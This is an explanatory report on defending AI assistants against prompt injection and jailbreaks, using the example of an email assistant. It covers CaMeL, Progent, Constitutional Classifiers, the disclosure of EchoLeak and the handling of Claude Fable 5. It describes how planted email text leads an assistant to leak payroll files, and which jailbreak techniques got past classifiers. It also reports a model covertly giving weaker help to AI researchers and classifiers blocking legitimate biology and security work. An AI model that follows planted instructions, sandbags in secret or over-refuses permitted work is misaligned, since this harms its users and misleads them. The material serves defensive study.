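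### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

These rules apply to the assistant as a whole. Splitting it in two can restore some of the lost functions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that takes the user's instructions and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes values between them. Nina's summary would work as follows:

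1. The privileged model sees Nina's request and asks for a summary of today's mail.
2. The orchestrator gives the mail to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as `$SUMMARY`. The privileged model learns only that name.
3. The privileged model asks the orchestrator to show `$SUMMARY` to Nina. The orchestrator fills in the text.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot search or send. The instruction can still distort the summary. The privileged model cannot read the mail to decide what to do next, so Nina can't ask it to handle whatever comes in.

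Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include this design among six patterns. For Nina's assistant, they compare as follows:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, but the model cannot summarise mail either |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the content of those calls, such as the wording of a reply |
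| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as "urgent" or "not urgent" | Get its own email misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model acts and a quarantined model reads | Distort the text that the quarantined model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any mail | Distort the text that the program handles |
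| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the model's context once the model has acted on it | Almost anything, because this pattern protects against hostile text in the request itself |

Developers can combine these patterns. With a fixed plan, Nina's assistant could read mail, search files and write to Tom, but could not also write to the stranger. But the plan does not fix what the assistant searches for. The planted text could make the assistant search for the payroll file instead of the delivery date, and it would then send Tom the payroll.

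### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also controls where data can go. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For Nina's message to Tom, the program might be:

```
mail     = read_mail(today)
question = reader("Find Tom's question about delivery", mail)
found    = search_files(question)
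reply    = reader("Answer the question from these files", question, found)
send_message("tom@supplier.example", reply)
```

Here `reader` is the quarantined model. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the call would break the policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, as TechSpot explains.

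Suppose the stranger's email makes the reader return "payroll" as Tom's question. The search finds the payroll file, which only Nina and the finance department may read. The reply inherits that restriction, so the interpreter does not send it to Tom. If Nina had asked the assistant to answer whoever wrote about a delivery, the recipient's address would have come from untrusted mail, and a strict policy would block the message or require Nina's confirmation.

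Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until the CaMeL paper. Narisetty and colleagues summarise the developers' results: CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so at the same prices it would cost nearly three times as much to run. Someone also has to write the security policies, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use the interpreter.

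### Progent: rules on each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, avoid that rebuilding by placing a check between an existing agent and its tools. The check compares every tool call with a list of rules. For Nina's request, the list might be:

```
allow read_mail      when date = today
allow search_files   when query = "delivery date"
allow send_message   when recipient = Tom
```

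Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so calls 3 and 4 fail. The agent receives an error message that repeats Nina's request, and it can still make call 5. Unlike CaMeL, Progent does not track where a value came from, so these rules would let the assistant send Tom anything it had already read, including other people's private emails.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so an LLM writes them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text. The LLM can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. For example, if Nina had asked the assistant to do whatever Tom's email requested, the assistant might need permission to use new tools. An attacker could try to get permissions the same way.

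Progent handles this by comparing the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

that is, when the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A solver, which is a program that can determine whether a logical formula holds for every possible input, checks this condition. Any other change requires approval. Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink, even if an attacker has fooled the LLM that writes the rules.

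On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept the agent about as useful. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

Both tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the rules. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore had no effect, and the results depended on how well the LLM wrote the rules. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the LLM's updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

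### Independent tests of these designs

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues reported a small reproduction of the Progent test. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and as the writer of the rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo and ran the whole test three times. The average attack success rates were:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
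|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The tasks most like Nina's don't test the defence, because the small model ignored the planted instructions in them even without Progent. The averages excluding those tasks are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

The adaptive attack used a single handwritten template that presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised. This was meant to get the LLM writing the rules to permit the action. The attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, perhaps because the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate could therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. Progent's developers had found success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% with their own adaptive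 attacks.

The reproduction also found greater drawbacks. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

Ma and colleagues tested more designs and models with AutoDojo, their automated attacker, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-4o mini. It includes DRIFT, in which an LLM helps judge each step while the agent runs, and ROPE, which blocks a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, if it came from untrusted text.

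| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 66.7% | 52.4% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.9% |

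CaMeL was the most secure, with an attack success rate of at most 1.8% on each of the five models tested. But it reduced usefulness by far more than the seven percentage points its developers had found. Even DeepSeek v4 Flash, which completed 89.5% of AgentDojo's tasks when undefended, completed only 38.6% with CaMeL. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it would have required writing extensive policies for each set of tasks. They cite an earlier evaluation in which CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks and had an attack success rate of zero, the same result as an agent that did nothing.

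Progent remained useful on AgentDojo but failed nearly every task on AgentDyn. Adapting the attack to DRIFT raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 2.6% to 6.4%, which suggests that DRIFT's LLM judge can be fooled like any other model. ROPE offered the best balance in this comparison, but Ma also led its development.

The AgentDyn results are relevant to a disagreement about how much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on the mail it reads. Narisetty and colleagues think many real tasks do depend on what the agent reads, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email turns out to be an invitation. They call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences. Progent's collapse on open-ended tasks supports their view, but there is little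 evidence on email itself. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's email tasks because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in more than half of their preliminary cases.

### Asking the user to approve

Meta's rule, CaMeL and Progent all rely on human approval when a task needs more than the rules allow. Nina's assistant, for example, could show her each message before sending it. She would probably notice a payroll file addressed to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect such checks to be fairly easy on a desktop computer but much harder by voice or on a smartwatch. They also warn that a message can contain stolen data in invisible characters, so even a careful user could approve it.

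People also stop reading permission prompts that are nearly always harmless. Willison describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid software developers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides which actions to allow, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

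Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default. People may also take more care with their own data than in a paid test, and may find an unfamiliar email address easier to recognise as suspicious than a harmful command. Even so, the refusal rate is so low that approval should not be the only barrier to a serious loss. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he worries about the 11% it would miss and prefers to keep dangerous tools and data out of an agent's reach.

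Progent's zero attack success rate under human review depended on a reviewer who removed every inappropriate rule. A hurried user might get much less protection. Nina would be more likely to stay alert if her assistant asked her only about unusual actions, such as writing to a new address, rather than about every message.

### Lockdown Mode and risk labels in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional control of this kind, which closes many of the routes stolen data could take out of ChatGPT. Organisations could use it from 13 February 2026, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

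In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so an attacker's server receives no live request that could carry data. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and may stop ChatGPT from showing images in ordinary replies. These restrictions apply whether or not a model recognises an attack.

Lockdown Mode's effect on Nina would depend on her account. On a personal account, it stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them where this would conflict with the mode's protections, so ChatGPT could no longer act as her full mail assistant. On an account her employer manages, an administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, rates reading from a trusted app as medium risk and making changes that outsiders might be able to see as high risk. An administrator who followed this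 advice would let the assistant read mail and search files, but not send messages to outsiders.

Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI says that enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features could still leak data. It intends the mode for people with sensitive data, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison welcomed the design but concluded from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

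OpenAI also attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to some features that connect to the network. For example, when a developer gives Codex internet access, the settings screen shows the label and explains the risk, but the label doesn't block anything. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers these features outside its standard warranties, and users should turn them on only if they understand and accept the additional risk. OpenAI may remove a label once it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

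### What stays exposed

Controls on an assistant's actions do not stop it from giving misleading answers. The stranger's email could make the assistant leave an urgent warning out of Nina's summary, or falsely tell her that a supplier has changed its bank details. If she then pays the wrong account herself, the assistant has made no forbidden tool call. CaMeL explicitly excludes such attacks from its protections, and Progent does not cover them either.

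Data can also leak through side channels, where an outsider infers a secret from what a system does. Suppose a program requests a web page only if Nina's files mention a merger. The request contains no text from the files, but the page's owner learns from its arrival that they mention a merger. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks against their own system, one using an indirect dependency like this and the other using an error that the attacker could trigger.

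Any defence that tracks sources also depends on correct labels. If Nina pastes text from a stranger's website into her request, the system treats it as her own instruction. An email from Tom may contain a stranger's forwarded words, or an attacker may have sent it from his account. FIDES, a Microsoft design that also labels data, treats a source as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified in enough detail how to assign labels in practice.

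The hardest attacks to block use only actions that the task requires. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. An attacker rewrites the bill as an ordinary invoice with a different account number, and the agent pays the attacker. A defence that treats every account number from a file as untrusted would stop the theft, but also stop the agent from paying genuine bills without help.

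Nina would face the same problem if she asked the assistant to reply to the stranger with whatever information the email requested. The assistant would need to read the stranger's email, search her files and write to the stranger, which is everything the original attack required. A strict policy on who may read each file could still protect the payroll. Nina would have to decide herself whether this stranger should receive files she shares with customers.

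## How developers defend against jailbreaks

Developers defend against jailbreaks by inspecting conversations and acting against accounts that misuse the model. They use these methods because limiting an agent's tools does little when the attacker is the user and the harmful output is often just information. Approval prompts don't help either, because the user giving approval wants the attack to succeed.

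A malicious request can look exactly like a legitimate one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A pharmacologist and someone planning a poisoning might use the same words to ask how these toxins work.

### One request, several layers

Suppose a user disguises a request for help with a chemical weapon. On a commercial chatbot with a full set of safeguards, these layers could stop it:

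1. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, scores the request before the main model answers.
2. The main model has learned in training to refuse such requests.
3. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway.
4. Monitoring software looks for patterns across conversations, such as an account that keeps triggering the classifiers or a forbidden project split into innocent-looking questions.
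5. The developer's staff can investigate the account and restrict or close it.
6. Once the developer learns of a jailbreak that works, it retrains the classifiers on examples of it.

Refusal training alone is a weak defense against people who try to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replayed a sample of prompts from people attacking one of the company's models. The attack success rate was about 16% on a model without refusal training and 14% on a model with it. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low, probably because many attackers had reworded their questions until they asked for something else. On a harder set of artificial jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against a model with only refusal training.

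Monitoring requires the developer to keep records. Anthropic now stores all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days. It does this partly to find attacks spread over many requests, and says it will not train models on this data.

### Why developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on defending against these jailbreaks because an untrained person trying to produce a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell right answers from wrong ones. A method that worked on only one question in ten would not give that person enough help to finish.

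They illustrate this with a process of *N* steps. Their most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at every step is then

0.6^*N*

which is about 0.6% for ten steps. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere.

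Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked its testers to find a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection is strongest for skilled attackers, since a trained chemist may need only one missing answer, which a narrow jailbreak can provide.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, it may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify a restricted chemical. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category. Software then translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. The training data also includes ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the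 list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is finished. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if an estimate passes a threshold. The user has already read the earlier text, so a later, lower estimate cannot undo a stop. Training gradually takes this into account by using the highest estimate so far:

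*P*ₜ = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens. A harmless training example therefore counts against the classifier if even one of its estimates is high.

### Three tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to jailbreak it, of whom about 183 took an active part. The researchers offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports described methods that got answers to more than six questions, but none described a method that got answers to all ten.

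The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was harmless or by producing very long answers that earned points through their length. One report seemed to succeed on all ten questions, but a programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. The team then built a less strict version for blocking chemical weapons content, which needed less computation, and tested it on artificial jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the new classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7%, and they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that chance could explain. The best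 evidence from human attackers therefore comes from the prototype rather than this more usable version.

A public challenge in February 2025 tested Anthropic's classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four entrants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The challenge was easier than a real attack because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, and because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only in a laboratory. It was harder in that participants had only a week, a limit real attackers do not face.

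### The cheaper second version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a longer text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such disguises also make the model less competent. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

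Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. To save money they then put a cheap check in front of an expensive one, and finally replaced the cheap check with a probe that reads the main model's internal activity, which the computer has already calculated. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot stop an answer. In a trial on real traffic it passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the expensive classifier. For those, the system combines the two scores:

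final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, counting as "serious" any attack that answered more than five of the eight target questions:

| System | Added computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious attacks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
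|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then expensive check | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the security gain is less certain because so few attacks succeeded that chance could explain much of the difference between the systems. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the third system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

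Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the original paper. Compared with the rebuilt first version in the table, the drop is about a third. The lower rate still means one refusal in 2,000 requests, and some of those refusals may have been justified.

### Claude Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers, because it judged that the model could seriously help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The same happens with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. These substitutions affected fewer than 5% of sessions. A substitute answer is more useful to an honest user than a refusal,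 and it gives an attacker only what the weaker model could already provide.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this its "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only material in the margin. The company thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims instead to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort to find that it can detect and block them before many people use them.

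The approach was publicly tested early on, when Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, so in the company's view the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written at a US think tank while the model was still offline, describes the jailbreak's severity as contested.

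Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks, and it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

In July Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. The level depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, however shocking its output looks. The same jailbreak can therefore drop to a lower level as other tools improve.

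### Expert hours as a measure

If developers aim to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, the natural measure is how long a skilled person needs to find one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But for biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from ten minutes to seven hours according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI.

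The increase comes from deliberate work on safeguards. Davies found that a model's general ability explains only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks. Protection is also strongest where developers have concentrated their efforts. Getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content.

Results from 2026 do not show this rapid rise continuing. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours, and that OpenAI blocked the ones AISI reported.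 CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single questions to Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic called this progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said at the end of June that nobody had found a complete one. CNAS attributes part of the change to a stronger automated attack that AISI developed in February 2026. However, the earlier 40-fold rise concerned biology, so the figures do not form a single trend.

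Hours also depend on who is testing and what tools they use. The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimated an attacker's costs in dollars, running the same attacks on four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both cost much less to jailbreak. The costs varied more than a hundredfold. An attacker who can choose between products will choose the cheapest to jailbreak, so one developer's safeguards protect the public less than one would expect from its own figures.

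Single harmful answers remain much easier to get. AI4I ran a program that rewrites refused prompts, and it succeeded on 11.5% of harmful goals with Opus 4.8 and 6.1% with Fable 5. 0DIN, a company that pays for jailbreak reports, found that 130 methods in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 11 on Fable 5. It expected to find more, because the suspension had cut its testing short.

A long discovery time can also overstate how well a defense protects, because copying a jailbreak takes almost no effort. The only universal jailbreak that testers found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If its finder had published it and a thousand people had used it before Anthropic noticed, that would have averaged six minutes of search time per user. Protection therefore depends as much on how quickly the developer detects and blocks a jailbreak as on how long it took to find, and outsiders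 have far less evidence about detection.

### Legitimate users who get blocked

Fable 5's cautious launch hurt biologists most. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, because otherwise it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, retrained the classifier, and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

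Security professionals have a similar problem. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block people from writing exploits and testing a client's defences, although both are ordinary work in the field, because only the person's identity and authorisation separate them from crime. The company therefore verifies users and gives approved ones a less restricted model. This helps a hospital or a large security firm more than a student or an independent researcher, who may find it harder to prove good intentions. Customers' complaints also influence the settings. Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 in September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the release as an example of developers having to address customer concerns as well as improve their models.

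At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how AI researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Within two days of the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Willison welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction altogether. Secrecy has some defensive value, because an attacker who sees a notice knows which attempts to revise. But users cannot work around a restriction they do not know about, and a researcher who unknowingly receives worse answers may draw false conclusions from them.

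### Models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, loses all the outer layers of defence. Anyone can run the model on their own computers without a classifier, and the developer has no accounts to close or traffic to monitor. The developer also cannot retrain copies that people have already downloaded. Davies reports that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

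Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Sharma and colleagues point out that attempts to make a trained model "unlearn" something often leave traces of it. Leaving the material out of the training data avoids that problem but is harder to adapt when a new danger appears, whereas developers can change a classifier's constitution in weeks.

Safeguards on closed models are still worth having while those models can do dangerous things that downloadable ones cannot, but that lead can be short. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same software flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, and Moonshot has published the weights of its K2 models. Anthropic cites the result as evidence that the jailbreak was minor. But the result also means that blocking those requests on Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could get the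 same help elsewhere, while honest programmers still dealt with false alarms.

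## How flaws without a fix are reported and disclosed

Security researchers and software companies handle most flaws through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the details become public after an agreed time. This procedure suits prompt injection and jailbreaks poorly because the fix may never arrive. Researchers and companies have therefore had to decide which problems to report, which reports to pay for, and whether to publish attacks that will keep working.

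### The ordinary procedure

Suppose a researcher discovers that version 4.1 of a photo editor runs hidden code when it opens a specially made image. The usual steps are:

1. The researcher privately sends the company the image and instructions for reproducing the fault.
2. The company confirms the fault. The company or another authorised body gives the flaw a number in the CVE catalogue (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list that lets everyone refer to the same flaw in the same way.
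3. The company corrects the code and releases version 4.2.
4. The company and the researcher publish. The catalogue entry lists the affected versions, and a severity score from 0 to 10 helps users decide how urgently to update.

Researchers often set a 90-day deadline and publish the flaw when it passes, with or without a patch, which gives slow companies a reason to act. Many companies also run bug bounties, programmes that pay for reports of flaws. Google's bounty for AI flaws also has a 90-day window, according to SQ Magazine.

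### Where the procedure breaks down

A photo editor has a single maker who can repair it, but a jailbreak may work on models from several developers. A company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model can change the assistant but not the model, so a researcher who hijacks the assistant may not know whether to tell that company or the model's developer.

A fault in a photo editor may appear every time someone opens a certain image, but a language model can answer the same input differently each time. Small differences in version, settings or earlier conversation also change the odds that an attack works. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), by two Google employees, explains that even a well-written report with a video is sometimes not enough to reproduce a fault. When a reported attack fails, Google's staff cannot tell whether they made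 a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. That is 5 attempts for an attack that works half the time, 29 for one that works 10% of the time, and 299 for one that works 1% of the time. Staff who stop after ten attempts would usually reject a genuine report of the 1% attack.

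The maker of the photo editor can also fix the flaw by correcting a few lines of code, and users are safe once they install version 4.2. Retraining a model against one attack may leave many rewordings that still work, and there may be no safe version for users to install. Brown and Jaycox note that a fault can disappear and come back as a model's training changes, so an attack that fails today may succeed after the next update.

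### Separating a product's flaws from a model's weakness

Companies have kept much of the old procedure by distinguishing between a model's general susceptibility to manipulation and a concrete flaw in a product. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, illustrates such a flaw with a customer service chatbot that has an order lookup tool. Someone uses prompt injection to make the chatbot call the tool without proper authorisation, and it returns another customer's order.

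The chatbot's developer can fix this by having the tool check who is logged in. The attacker can still fool the model afterwards, but the tool will return only the attacker's own orders. The developer is responsible for fixing the flaw and can test whether the fix worked. If the attacker instead persuades the chatbot to say something offensive, no comparable check exists. Intigriti argues that the usual severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), suits the leaked order but not the offensive reply, which harms people or the company's reputation.

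Google made a similar distinction before it had a bounty for AI. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, from abuse risks, which often come with useful features. Google may keep such a feature and add protections that make large-scale misuse harder.

The distinction gives developers something to repair, but it can also make a weakness look smaller than it is. Each reported leak is treated as a separate flaw with its own fix, but no report or deadline covers the susceptibility behind all of them.

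### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, received the number CVE-2025-32711. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it as the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open the malicious email or follow a link.

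*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four conditions that the attack combined: an outsider could send an email that Copilot would later read, Copilot had access to internal content, the model followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and Copilot's output could trigger a request to an external server. In Aim's demonstration, the planted instructions made Copilot collect data from outside the malicious email and put it into such a request, where the attacker could read it.

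Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported no known attacks on them. Aim withheld its account until June 2025, well past the customary 90 days. The procedure worked to the extent that the researchers reported a specific route by which data could leave, and Microsoft closed it before the public learned of it.

Copilot's model could still treat text in an email as an instruction, so it could still give a false summary, or leak data if someone found another way to send it out. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a malicious email made the assistant search the inbox and hide the results in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the user to click the link. The later leak from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork sent data out by another route. Microsoft could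 fix each product flaw, but the model remained susceptible to instructions hidden in text, and the next researcher could exploit that.

A more general repair removes a whole type of route by which data can leak. After a similar report, for example, Amazon stopped its assistant Amazon Q for Business from displaying links, so users also lose legitimate ones.

EchoLeak also shows how awkwardly severity scores fit these attacks. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both assumed that the attacker needed no privileges and no help from the user, so both used the same figure for ease of exploitation, about 3.9. They judged the impact differently:

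| | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| National Vulnerability Database | 3.6 + 3.9 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft | 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) | 9.3 |

Microsoft counted harm beyond the vulnerable component, which changes the impact formula and adds the factor of 1.08. It also counted a small risk that an attacker could alter data. Neither calculation has a term for the attack success rate. An attack that works one time in twenty could get the same score as one that always works, unless the scorer rates it as more complex.

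Outsiders also find it hard to check whether anyone has exploited a flaw in a hosted service. *Compositional Threat Analysis* gives the example of ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature that worked when a user had connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might see no trace of the theft in its own logs. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

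### What the bounty programmes pay for

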